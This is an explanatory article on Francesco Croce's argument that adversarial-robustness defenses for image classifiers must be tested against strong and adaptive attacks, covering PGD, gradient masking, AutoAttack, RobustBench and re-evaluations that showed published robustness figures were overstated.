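# Francesco Croce's argument that AI defenses must be tested against adaptive attacks

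## What does it take to show that an AI defense works?

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to give correct answers even when someone deliberately alters its inputs to make it fail. Researchers have written thousands of papers on the subject. Many propose defenses, which are training methods or extra components meant to make a model harder to fool.

Francesco Croce, a computer scientist, has argued since 2019, with various co-authors, that many defenses look stronger than they are because researchers test them with attacks that are weak or do not suit the defense. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) says that poor evaluation "gives a wrong impression of robustness" and leaves the field unable to tell good ideas from bad ones. It calls for every new defense to face a strong standard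 test as a minimum. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), which presents a public ranking of defended image classifiers, calls for attacks built for the particular defense where the standard test looks unreliable.

Croce completed a doctorate at the University of Tübingen in 2023 under Matthias Hein, who co-authored much of this work, and then worked as a postdoctoral researcher at EPFL in Lausanne. Since October 2025 he has been an assistant professor at Aalto University and a principal investigator at the ELLIS Institute Finland, a machine learning research institute.

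### Adversarial examples, threat models and robust accuracy

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly to make a model get it wrong. Aalto University's *The research puzzle of when humans and AI don’t see eye to eye* mentions a picture of a dog that a neural network mistakes for a bird after a few pixels of noise are added. Croce and Hein define the term formally for a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into fixed classes. If the classifier assigns an image x to the correct class, a second image z is an adversarial example for x when the classifier assigns z to a different class and the distance between x and z is at most a small number ε.

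A threat model states what the attacker knows and which changes to the input are allowed, including how to measure the distance and how large ε may be. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) also includes the attacker's goal, which may be any wrong answer or one particular wrong answer. Work on images usually caps the change to each pixel. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, RobustBench sets the cap at 8/255, so a colour value on a scale from 0 to 255 may change by at most 8. RobustBench also assumes a white-box attack, which uses the model's internals, whereas a black-box attack uses only its outputs. The white-box assumption follows Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, that a system's security should not depend on keeping its method secret.

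Carlini and colleagues concede that such limits match real threats poorly. But they argue that the limits are precise, and that a model that fails under them will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too.

Robust accuracy is the share of inputs a classifier gets right under every allowed change. It is hard to measure because a single change that causes an error, however rare, makes the input count as wrong. A researcher can estimate ordinary accuracy from a few hundred or a few thousand sample inputs, but sampling is nearly useless for finding rare failures. Carlini and colleagues point out that a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing a system that fails once in a billion. An attack instead searches deliberately for the worst change.

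### Upper bounds from attacks, lower bounds from proofs

When the search succeeds, it proves that the classifier can be fooled on that image, and anyone can check by running the classifier on the adversarial example. When the search fails, there may be no adversarial example, or the attacker may have stopped too early, searched in the wrong direction or made a programming error. Carlini and colleagues write that attacks very often fail only because of a correctable error in how researchers apply them. The burden is therefore unequal, as Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) observe in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, because the defender has to show that no attack works, while the attacker needs only one that does.

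Suppose a classifier labels 100 test images correctly, and attack A produces adversarial examples for 40 of them. The other 60 survive, so the defense's inventors report a robust accuracy of 60%. Somebody else then runs attack B, and only 25 images survive both attacks. A third attack might break some of those, so the true robust accuracy is at most 25%, and the first figure was at least 35 percentage points too high.

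Robust accuracy has to be counted image by image, because a real attacker would use whichever attack works on each image. Suppose a defense classifies 60 of 100 images correctly under attack A and 50 under attack B. A table listing these scores separately suggests a robust accuracy of 50%, but the true figure is lower if attack A succeeds on any of the 50 images that withstand attack B. Athalye and colleagues and Carlini and colleagues therefore both recommend reporting the worst result for each image.

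Attacks give only an upper bound on robust accuracy, while a formal proof gives a lower bound. If a proof establishes that no allowed change can alter the classifier's answer on 10 of the 100 images, the true figure lies between 10% and the 25% upper bound from attacks. Croce, Rauber and Hein (2019), in *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness*, drew the same contrast for single images, where an attack gives an upper bound on the smallest change that fools the classifier and a proof gives a lower bound.

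Proofs would be better evidence, but they were hard to obtain for networks of useful size. The networks in that 2019 paper consist of units that pass on positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Such a network divides the space of possible images into regions and behaves as a simple linear function inside each one, so a computer can easily find the smallest change that fools the network there. Checking every region would give the exact answer, but there are far too many. The largest network in the paper had over 2.8 million neurons, and the program checked only 400 or 500 regions. Because it searches only some of the regions, the method is still an attack and can miss smaller fooling changes in the others.

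Croce and colleagues write in RobustBench that computing robust accuracy exactly is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, which means that no known method does it efficiently in all cases. Proofs that need less computation give only a lower bound, often far below the true value, especially if the designers did not train the network with the proof in mind. Carlini and colleagues prefer proofs where they are available, but note that a proof covers only the particular images on which somebody ran it, and that the best defenses of the time without proofs had an estimated robustness orders of magnitude better than those with them. For large networks, this left attacks as the practical way to measure robustness.

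### How the standard attack works

The usual attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, established as the field's reference. It needs a loss function, a number that grows as the classifier's answer gets worse, and the gradient of that loss, which gives for each pixel the direction of change that raises the loss. With a cap on each pixel, the attack runs as follows:

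1. Start from the original image, or from a random point within the allowed changes.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Move every pixel by a small fixed amount α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Pull any pixel that has moved further than ε from its original value back to the limit. This is the projection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times, then check whether the classifier's answer has changed.

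One round is xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ, y))), where L is the loss, y is the correct class and Π is the projection.

Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images. The final losses clustered tightly, without extreme outliers, which gave them some reason to trust the method. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do significantly better, though they allowed that isolated points with higher loss might exist. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack.

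Croce and Hein found two weaknesses in the way people use PGD. The first is the fixed step size α. A badly chosen step size gives poor results, and running more rounds does not help because the loss levels off after a few. The second is the usual loss, cross-entropy, whose gradient shrinks towards zero as the classifier's confidence in the correct class approaches 100%. Multiplying all of a classifier's class scores by a large constant changes none of its decisions, so its robust accuracy stays the same. But it brings the confidence so close to 100% that the computer rounds the gradient to zero, which leaves PGD with no direction to follow. Croce and Hein did the reverse with a published CIFAR-10 model whose gradients were almost entirely zero. When they divided its scores by a constant, PGD, which had been ineffective, gave a much more accurate estimate of the model's robust accuracy.

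### Gradient masking

That model is an example of gradient masking, also called gradient obfuscation, in which a defense makes gradients useless to the attacker without removing the adversarial examples. Athalye and colleagues studied defenses whose design causes this and distinguished three forms of it.

Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, usually because the defense contains an operation with no usable slope. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A small change to the pixel either does nothing or flips a digit. Stochastic gradients come from defenses that make random choices at test time, such as resizing the image by a random amount, so a gradient computed for one choice can be misleading for the next. Vanishing or exploding gradients come from defenses that put the image through many rounds of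 computation before classifying it. The gradient shrinks to nothing or grows out of control as it is carried back through those rounds.

Attackers can get around the first form with Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation. Computing a gradient takes two passes through the network, a forward one from image to answer and a backward one from answer to pixels. The attacker runs the real defense in the forward pass, but in the backward pass replaces the component that interferes with the gradient with a smooth function that approximates it. Many defenses "clean" the image before classification, and since the cleaned image closely resembles the original, the attacker can run the backward pass as if the cleaning step were not there. The approximation makes each gradient slightly inaccurate. These errors matter little over many rounds, though the attack often needs more rounds than usual. Using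 the substitute in both passes works far less well, and fails completely against some defenses.

Expectation over Transformation is a method for attacking defenses that use randomness. At each step, the attacker averages the gradient over several random draws and follows that average. Using ten draws reduced the accuracy of stochastic activation pruning, a defense that switches off neurons at random, to zero. For defenses with long chains of computation, Athalye and colleagues also describe a change of variables that avoids differentiating through the chain.

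They tried these tools on nine defenses accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations, all of which claimed white-box robustness without a formal proof. Seven relied on masked gradients. The attacks broke six of these completely and one partly, always within the threat model the defense's inventors had chosen. Random resizing had kept 32.8% accuracy under its inventors' strongest attack, and the inventors had dismissed an attack over more of the random choices as "computationally impossible." Averaging over the randomness reduced accuracy to zero. Accuracy for thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training, in which the model learns from adversarial examples, dropped from 80% to 30%, well below what adversarial training achieves alone.

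In the thermometer paper, adversarial examples made for a different model cut accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack only cut it to 80%. An attacker with full access can do everything an outsider can, so a white-box attack that does worse is probably broken. It is equally suspicious if random guessing finds adversarial examples that PGD misses, or if an attack still fails on some images when it can change them without limit.

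Nine papers from one conference are a small sample, but it included every accepted defense that met the study's criteria, not just weak ones. Two defenses performed as their inventors had claimed: the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, which kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and a related method. Their inventors had tested them against strong attacks from the start.

### The 2019 guidelines and the adaptive attack

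A year later Carlini and colleagues, including Athalye, Mądry and Croce's co-author Jonas Rauber, turned this experience into a checklist. They recommend that researchers state a precise threat model, attack the complete defense, try very different kinds of attack, including some that do not use gradients, and check that doubling the number of rounds does not raise the attack's success. Above all, they say, inventors should try as hard as they can to break their own defense. Running existing attacks with default settings is not enough, because other researchers developed those attacks and settings against earlier defenses. Carlini and colleagues also warn against following the list mechanically, because a useless defense could satisfy every item. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) later extended the checklist to defenses that alter the input or the model during each prediction, in *Evaluating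 the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, where "adaptive" describes the defense and not the attack.

Croce and Hein call the guidelines seminal but found that even researchers who tried to follow them could evaluate their defenses poorly. They blame the lack of a reliable procedure that works without being retuned for each defense, and they designed AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, to provide one.

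The guidelines mainly emphasize adaptive attacks. Athalye and colleagues had already described these as attacks constructed after a defense is fully specified, with knowledge of how it works and no restriction except the threat model. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, define them as attacks "specifically designed to target a given defense". By their count, almost no defense papers used one in 2017, a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. But Tramèr and colleagues found that many authors had reused an attack that once broke an older defense without asking what the new defense required. Against the new defense, such an attack is static, meaning fixed in advance and run unchanged, even though it was adaptive when it was first built.

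## How far did published defenses for image classifiers overstate their robustness?

Croce's first broad comparison of attacks dates from 2019. He and his colleagues used their search through linear regions to look for adversarial examples that the usual attacks had missed.

### Searching one linear region at a time

The search is easy inside a single region because the boundary between two classes is flat there. Finding the nearest point across that boundary is a convex problem, so the program cannot get stuck at a solution that is only locally best. The program solves one such problem for each wrong class and keeps the smallest change.

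Choosing the regions is harder. The program starts from training images that are similar to the original image but belong to other classes. It moves from each one in a straight line towards the original and stops where the classifier's prediction changes. It then picks random points near the best adversarial example so far, mostly on the side facing the original, and solves the problem in the region around each point. The boundary between two classes continues from one region into the next, so an adversarial example closer to the original is probably nearby.

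This attack measures the size of a change by its l2 distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel. MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has images of 784 pixels with values from 0 to 1. An l2 distance of 2.0 is enough to turn four pixels from black to white, or to change all 784 by about 0.07. The more common limit, a cap on the change to each pixel, is a limit on the l∞ distance.

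Croce and colleagues compared their attack with PGD run from up to 10,000 starting points, the Carlini-Wagner attack run for up to 100,000 steps, and a fast attack called DeepFool. The gap was widest on an MNIST network adversarially trained against l∞ changes. At an l2 radius of 2.0, their attack reduced the network's robust accuracy to 3.2%, compared with 53.6% for PGD, 64.4% for Carlini-Wagner and 91.8% for DeepFool.

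That network had never trained on l2 changes, so its collapse does not refute the l∞ robustness its inventors had measured. But it does reveal a weakness in the rival attacks, since anyone relying on them would have thought the network fairly robust to l2 changes too. On other networks the rivals sometimes did slightly better. PGD cut accuracy to 36.6% on an MNIST network trained against l2 changes, at a radius of 2.5, while the new attack cut it only to 41.6%. On CIFAR-10 the Carlini-Wagner attack was a little stronger on average. The new attack had a much better worst case. Across the main experiments, its accuracy estimates were never more than 5 percentage points above the best rival's, while each rival's estimate was at least 50 points too high in at least one case.

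The method exploits the structure of a family of networks, but nobody tailored it to a particular defense. It was also slow, taking 150 hours on one graphics processor to attack 500 CIFAR-10 images, while DeepFool took less than a minute.

### Automatic step sizes

For AutoAttack, Croce and Hein returned to searches that need less computation and removed the settings that users had been getting wrong. Two of its four attacks use Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically, so the user chooses only the number of rounds.

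Auto-PGD starts with a step of 2ε, long enough to move a pixel from one end of its allowed range to the other. With a budget of 100 rounds, it checks its progress after rounds 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step if fewer than three quarters of the rounds since the last check raised the loss, or if it kept the step size at the last check and the highest loss found hasn't increased since. After halving, it resumes from the image with the highest loss so far. This lets it search the allowed changes widely at first and then refine the best result.

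Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of ordinary PGD on 43 models, using the same number of rounds and restarts. With the cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 models, but the average improvement was small. It left an average robust accuracy of 54.00%, compared with 54.84% for the best fixed setting of ordinary PGD. Replacing cross-entropy with a new loss that Croce and Hein proposed made more difference, lowering Auto-PGD's figure to 48.53%.

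### A loss that ignores the scale of the scores

A classifier gives each class a raw score, called a logit. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. Write z for the scores, p for the probabilities and y for the correct class. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is then

∇CE = (p_y − 1)∇z_y + Σ p_i∇z_i,

where the sum runs over the wrong classes. The factor p_y − 1 controls how strongly the attack pushes down the score of the correct class.

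If the scores are (3, 1, 0) and the first class is correct, its probability is 0.84 and the factor has a size of about 0.16. Multiplying every score by 10 shrinks the factor to about two in a billion. Neural networks usually run in single precision, which keeps about seven significant digits, so the computer stores the probability as exactly 1 and the factor as 0. The gradient then loses the term that lowers the correct class's score. With a multiplier of 100, the probabilities of the wrong classes also become too small to store, and the whole gradient is zero.

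Croce and Hein's replacement is the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss:

DLR = −(z_y − max z_i) / (z_π1 − z_π3).

Here max z_i is the highest score among the wrong classes, while z_π1 and z_π3 are the highest and third-highest scores overall. For scores of (3, 1, 0), the loss is −(3 − 1)/(3 − 0), or −0.67. For (30, 10, 0), it is −20/30, also −0.67. Multiplying all the scores by the same positive number changes the top and bottom of the fraction equally, and a constant added to all of them cancels out.

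The bottom of the fraction uses the third-highest score because, while the classifier is right, the top is the gap between the two highest scores. Dividing by that same gap would always give −1, leaving the attack no gradient to follow. The loss becomes positive only when the classifier gets the image wrong.

An older alternative, the Carlini-Wagner loss, uses the gap between scores without dividing it by anything. It avoids the problem with probabilities, but an extreme rescaling of the scores could still make it fail. On individual models it did up to 21 points worse than the DLR loss and never more than 5 points better.

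### The four attacks

AutoAttack runs Auto-PGD once with cross-entropy, then with a targeted form of the DLR loss, aiming at the nine highest-scoring wrong classes one at a time.

The third attack is FAB, short for Fast Adaptive Boundary, from Croce and Hein's *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019). Despite its name, FAB works the same way on every defense. It treats the boundary between classes near the current image as flat and moves towards it, while also pulling back towards the original image. Whenever it crosses into a wrong class, it moves a tenth of the way back to the original and continues, so the change to the image keeps getting smaller. FAB has no step size to tune. It uses only the direction of the gradient of the score differences, so rescaling the scores does not affect it.

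The fourth attack, Square Attack, is a black-box method that needs only the class scores. It never computes a gradient, so gradient masking does not affect it. As described in *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019), it starts by adding vertical stripes of colour to the image. It then changes the colour of a randomly placed square and keeps the change if the correct class's score falls relative to the highest score among the other classes. The squares get smaller as the search continues.

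AutoAttack counts an image as broken if any of its four attacks succeeds. It uses the same settings for every defense, which makes it a static attack.

### What happened to 49 published models

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 models that make no random choices, most of them from papers at leading conferences. Robust accuracy was lower than the published figure for 48 of the models and 0.03 points higher for the other. It was more than 10 points lower for 13 models, and more than 30 points lower for eight of those.

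The median gap is 3.9 points, but the average is 10.6 because a minority of defenses had much larger gaps. For 27 models, the published figure was less than 5 points too high, the sort of error a somewhat stronger attack corrects. AutoAttack reduced most of the eight defenses with the largest gaps to about 1% robust accuracy or less.

The table gives robust accuracy in percent for four CIFAR-10 models against attacks that can change each pixel by at most 8/255. Carmon and colleagues combined adversarial training with extra training images. Pang and colleagues proposed the last defense in the table in *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness* (2019), replacing cross-entropy in training with a loss that pulls the network's internal representation of each image towards a fixed centre for its class.

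| Model | Published | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | FAB | Square Attack | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 47.04 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 |
| Carmon and colleagues | 62.5 | 61.74 | 59.54 | 60.12 | 66.63 | 59.53 |
| Wang and Zhang | 66.9 | 69.62 | 29.73 | 29.10 | 66.77 | 26.93 |
| Pang and colleagues, without adversarial training | 31.4 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 |

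Wang and Zhang's model was almost 20 points more robust than that of Mądry and colleagues on the published figures, but 17 points less robust under AutoAttack. The two models with the highest published figures in this group of 25, 68.7% and 66.9%, both scored below the older model of Mądry and colleagues under AutoAttack. For anyone choosing which idea to build on, this reversal is a worse problem than if every figure had been overstated by a few points.

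Adversarial training largely held up. The most robust CIFAR-10 models all used some variation of it, and extra training data did improve robustness. However, calling a method adversarial training did not guarantee that it was robust, since Wang and Zhang had also described theirs that way.

The most robust model on MNIST had been trained so that its robustness could be proved. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 93.96%, and a formal proof guaranteed at least 93.32%. Its true robust accuracy is therefore known to within one percentage point, which is very rare in this field.

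### Why one attack was not enough

Results for the model of Pang and colleagues show how misleading a test with a single attack can be. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy left 89.48% of the images correctly classified, only about 4 points below the model's accuracy on unaltered images, but FAB and the DLR version of Auto-PGD each reduced accuracy to zero.

Pang and colleagues knew that cross-entropy suited their model poorly, so they attacked it with PGD on their own new loss and reported 31.4% robust accuracy. In the FAB paper, Croce and Hein traced most of the failure of PGD with cross-entropy to the scale of the model's scores. That attack left 90.2% accuracy with either of two step sizes. After they divided the scores by a million, it left 12.9% with the smaller step and 2.5% with the larger one. FAB left 0.3% with no rescaling or tuning, so the reported 31.4% was more than 30 points too high.

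None of the four component attacks was reliable against every model. The DLR version of Auto-PGD was the most reliable, never more than 12 points behind the best attack, while each of the others fell at least 58 points behind on some model. FAB failed on every image against k-Winners-Take-All, a defense that makes the classifier's scores jump abruptly. Square Attack was the most effective against that defense and on all nine MNIST models, although it was usually the weakest on CIFAR-10.

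Combining attacks helps even when several of them work individually. The best single attack reduced the accuracy of Wang and Zhang's model to 29.10%, and all four together reduced it to 26.93%, because the attacks succeeded on partly different images.

### How representative the 49 models were

The 49 models are not independent tests, because some come from the same paper. The 13 with gaps above 10 points come from ten papers. Conference reviewers had rejected two of those papers, but the other eight were accepted with seriously inflated results.

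Some published figures covered only part of the test set, so a small share of the difference may come from the choice of images. Croce and Hein had to retrain three models from released code, and one of these showed the largest drop, from a published 64.25% to zero. Several researchers did not reply or could not supply a model, so nobody knows how their defenses would have done.

Croce and Hein also tested defenses that make random choices, in nine cases from three papers. Every result was below the published figure, seven of them by more than 10 points. In three cases, they averaged the gradient over 20 draws at each step of the attack. Randomness had little influence in the other six, so they attacked those without averaging.

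### Later measurements

The scaling problem appeared again after 2020. *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2021) describes a defense that weights training images by how close they are to a class boundary. The defense looked robust against ordinary PGD, but rescaling the scores during the attack restored useful gradients and lowered its robust accuracy.

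*Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) examines the rounding errors. It builds on a simple correction that divides all the scores by the gap between the top two before computing cross-entropy. In the example above, (3, 1, 0) and (30, 10, 0) both become (1.5, 0.5, 0), so the factor is 0.37 in both cases. The paper's version recalculates the best scale at every step.

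They tested the corrected loss on models that included one with almost entirely vanished gradients, the same one Croce and Hein had used to demonstrate the problem. That model kept 79.12% accuracy under PGD with ordinary cross-entropy, 40.12% with the corrected loss, and 39.77% under AutoAttack. This is good evidence that scale was the main cause of that failure. Such extreme cases seem uncommon, since on 13 of the other 14 CIFAR-10 models in the same l∞ comparison, ordinary cross-entropy left accuracy only 1 to 4 points higher than AutoAttack did. The corrected loss usually came close to AutoAttack with far less computation, and it was stronger than the plain DLR loss on nearly every model. On one model, though, it left accuracy 7 points higher than AutoAttack did, so the mixture of attacks was still useful.

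Researchers still used AutoAttack as a standard test in 2026, for example in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026), but its results are only upper bounds on robustness. In *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied a defense that gives every real class a "dummy" twin. The model is trained to assign adversarial examples to the twin of the correct class. When it predicts a twin, the system maps that prediction back to the real class, so the final answer is still right.

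The easiest way for AutoAttack to move an image out of its correct class is to move it into that class's twin, which doesn't count as a successful attack. Yu and colleagues wrote a loss that lowers the scores of the correct class and its twin together. On CIFAR-10, with the usual cap of 8/255, robust accuracy dropped from 58.61% under AutoAttack to 29.52% under their attack. AutoAttack had therefore overstated the defense's robust accuracy by 29 points. Only nine of the 49 models that Croce and Hein tested in 2020 had a larger gap.

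## Can one standard test be enough, or does each defense need its own attack?

The attack on the dummy-class defense worked because Yu and colleagues had studied that defense and written a loss for it. Tramèr and colleagues argued in 2020 that every defense needs an attack designed for it. They picked thirteen defenses from papers at three leading machine learning conferences, aiming for a range of ideas, and reduced the accuracy of all thirteen well below the published claims. Nearly all the defenses' inventors had already tried an adaptive attack of their own.

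Tramèr and colleagues used only well-known techniques, and their attacks were simpler than the ones the defenses' inventors had tried. The main difficulty was choosing the right goal for each attack. One of the thirteen defenses, The Odds are Odd, adds random noise to an image and rejects the image if its class scores shift by an unusual amount. PGD is easy to detect this way because it makes the classifier unusually confident in a wrong answer. Attacks that look for the smallest change have the opposite problem, since they stop so close to the class boundary that noise often changes the answer again.

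Tramèr and colleagues instead took an ordinary image from another class and searched for a change that would give the attacked image the same scores as that image. The detector's inventors had reported catching 71.4% of adversarial examples. Against the new attack, the detector caught 17%, or 10% in a version with ten sources of noise. It caught none once the attackers also averaged over the noise. AutoAttack contains a PGD variant and a smallest-change attack, so a detector like this would probably reject much of what AutoAttack produces.

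Tramèr and colleagues concluded from cases like this that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". Croce and Hein published their automatic test, AutoAttack, the same year, but they write that it is not "the ultimate adversarial attack" and propose it only as the minimal test for any new defense.

Both positions can be right, because a fixed test can expose many false claims without exposing all of them. Four of the thirteen defenses also appear in Croce and Hein's experiments, as seven models. AutoAttack lowered each model's robust accuracy by more than 11 points from the published figure, with no adjustment except averaging over the random choices that one of the defenses makes. The positions differ on defenses that score well on AutoAttack, because Tramèr and colleagues would not trust such a score until somebody had seriously tried to break that particular defense.

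### How RobustBench combines the two views

An earlier website, RobustML, collected claims about defenses and relied on outsiders to submit attacks against them. Too few did. Croce and colleagues therefore run AutoAttack on every model in RobustBench themselves, and use adaptive attacks as a supplement. They accept only classifiers that meet three conditions:

- **The gradients are generally not zero.** Workarounds such as Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation have to suit the particular defense.
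- **The classifier makes no random choices.** A random classifier can answer differently each time it sees the same image, so even the meaning of robust accuracy changes.
- **The classifier does not run an optimization loop during prediction.** Computing gradients through such a loop is difficult or extremely expensive.

Croce and colleagues argue that defenses outside these limits, unless they come with a proof, often make gradient attacks harder without making the model much more robust.

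AutoAttack also checks whether its black-box attack did better than its white-box ones, the same warning sign that thermometer encoding showed. If Square Attack lowers robust accuracy more than 0.2 percentage points below the white-box result, the program prints a warning and RobustBench marks the entry as potentially unreliable. A separate column gives the lowest robust accuracy that any attack has achieved, including attacks that outsiders submit.

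For the three leading CIFAR-10 models in 2021, this column was at most 0.06 points below the AutoAttack figure. This small gap is weaker evidence than it seems that AutoAttack is enough, because the extra results came from the models' own inventors, who had added another general-purpose attack to AutoAttack rather than one designed for their models.

### The k-Winners-Take-All defense

The warning came from a single case, the k-Winners-Take-All defense that Xiao and colleagues published in 2020. In each layer, the network keeps only the largest values and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can change which values are kept, making the class scores jump. Tramèr and colleagues plotted the scores around an image and found flat stretches separated by jumps. A gradient computed on one stretch gives no information about the scores beyond the next jump.

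Xiao and colleagues reported 52.4% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, and AutoAttack reduced this to 18.50%. Square Attack, which ran after the white-box attacks, accounted for more than 10 points of the drop. Croce and colleagues therefore ran Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of one, which reduced accuracy to 7.40%. They call this a simple adaptive attack, although they changed only the number of restarts.

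Tramèr and colleagues reduced the robust accuracy of a k-Winners-Take-All model to 0.16%. At each of 100 steps, they averaged gradients from 20,000 random points around the image, which smoothed out the jumps. They attacked an adversarially trained ResNet-18 with a published robust accuracy of 50.0%, whereas the 52.4%, 18.50% and 7.40% figures are all for a DenseNet-121. The limits on the change to each pixel were almost identical, at 8/255 and 0.031, but the different networks may explain part of the gap between 7.40% and 0.16%.

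AutoAttack was enough to refute the published claim, but it made the model look more than twice as robust as the longer Square Attack did. AutoAttack's 18.50% would have been enough to decide whether to discard the idea. The tailored attack is more informative about whether the defense adds any robustness at all, since its 0.16% is far worse than adversarial training achieves without the defense.

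### Defenses that work during prediction

In their 2022 study, Croce and colleagues examined nine adaptive test-time defenses, most of which RobustBench's third condition would exclude. Some "purify" the image before classifying it, while others adjust the model's parameters or internal values for each image. This approach is attractive because a defense that can respond to each input has more freedom than a fixed model, but it made prediction take between 2 and 518 times as long as with the underlying model.

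All nine published figures were too high. The table covers four of the defenses, from papers by Shi et al., Yoon et al., Kang et al. and Hwang et al. It shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, in percent, when an attack can change each pixel by at most 8/255.

| Defense | Published | Re-tested | Underlying model alone | Prediction time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | 51.02 | 3.7 | 0.0 | 518× |
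| Yoon and colleagues | 69.71 | 33.7 | 0.0 | 176× |
| Kang and colleagues | 57.76 | 52.2 | 53.9 | 2× |
| Hwang and colleagues | 52.65 | 43.8 | 49.3 | 40× |

The two largest drops needed different attacks. Shi and colleagues' defense purifies an image in several small steps. Croce's team averaged the gradients over the intermediate images to push every step towards a wrong answer. Yoon and colleagues had tested their defense with Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, which was unnecessary because an attacker could compute the real gradient. Croce's team computed that gradient and averaged it over 200 random draws.

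Yoon and colleagues' defense still added a good deal of robustness to a model that had none, but its 33.7% was well below what fixed models of the time achieved. Five of the nine defenses started from an already robust model, and none of the five improved on it.

Four defenses, by Kang, Hwang, Wu and Mao and their respective colleagues, made the underlying model weaker. Wu and colleagues' defense lowered robust accuracy from 63.0% to 61.0%, and Mao and colleagues' lowered it from 59.4% to 58.4%. The evidence of harm is strongest for Hwang and colleagues' defense, which also lowered robust accuracy by about 5 points on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. The evidence is weaker for Wu and colleagues' defense, which made almost no difference to two other models. It is also weaker for Mao and colleagues' defense, because Croce's team had to test it on batches of 50 images instead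 of 512, which may have weakened it.

### How AutoAttack itself misled researchers

Some of the inflated figures came from AutoAttack. The full defense was hard to attack directly, so several inventors ran AutoAttack on the underlying model and then fed the resulting images to the defended one. This method, called a transfer attack, can work well when the two models are similar.

AutoAttack returns the original image when it fails to find an adversarial example or when the model already gets the image wrong. This is harmless when the only aim is to count successes on the model under attack. But the model beneath Kang and colleagues' defense withstood AutoAttack on 53.9% of images, so more than half the images used to test the full defense were unaltered. The defended model got most of them right, and its robust accuracy came out at 60.9%.

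Croce's team repeated the test with Auto-PGD and kept the altered image that raised the loss most, even if it did not fool the underlying model. Robust accuracy fell to 52.2%, almost 2 points below the underlying model's, whereas the earlier test had shown a gain of 7 points. Mao and colleagues, who proposed another defense, could have noticed something similar in their own results. They reported 67.79% under AutoAttack but 63.83% under the older and simpler Carlini-Wagner attack, with both attacks transferred from the underlying model.

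Croce and colleagues therefore recommend transferring unsuccessful attempts as well as successful ones. They also advise researchers to:

- use several black-box attacks to check that the full defense really is more robust than the model beneath it;
- attack the full defense with true gradients where possible, and try several approximations where it is not;
- average over any randomness, or fix the random choices at each step;
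- design an attack for the particular defense and be suspicious if it does worse than a standard one;
- weigh any gain in robustness against the extra computation.

Croce, who invented AutoAttack, and his colleagues could not offer a standard procedure for these defenses because the best attack differed from case to case. This supports Tramèr and colleagues. Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, reviews later work on purification defenses that clean images with a diffusion model, a type of image generator that removes noise. Their robustness collapsed when attackers computed the gradients and sampled the randomness correctly.

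### Objections to the compromise

A public ranking gives researchers a reason to build defenses that do well on its test. Croce and colleagues acknowledge this danger and invite outside attacks to counter it. The automatic warning can detect masked gradients, because it compares attacks that use gradients with one that does not, but it covers only part of the problem. The dummy-class defense can divert all four components of AutoAttack, including Square Attack, toward the twin of the correct class. If every component has the same wrong goal, comparing them is unlikely to reveal the mistake. Tramèr and colleagues had warned about this kind of failure in 2020, advising attackers to check that a higher loss always means a stronger attack.

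The three conditions also have drawbacks. RobustBench ranks only classifiers that always choose a class, so it excludes detectors that reject suspicious images. Croce and colleagues concede that its ban on randomness excludes some methods that can provide formal proofs of robustness. In 2022, they wrote that the conditions "may unnecessarily limit the development of robust models". They promised to relax them if reliable standard tests became available. So far the evidence mostly supports the ban on optimization loops, since none of the nine defenses in the 2022 study clearly improved on fixed models, though a better design could still do so.

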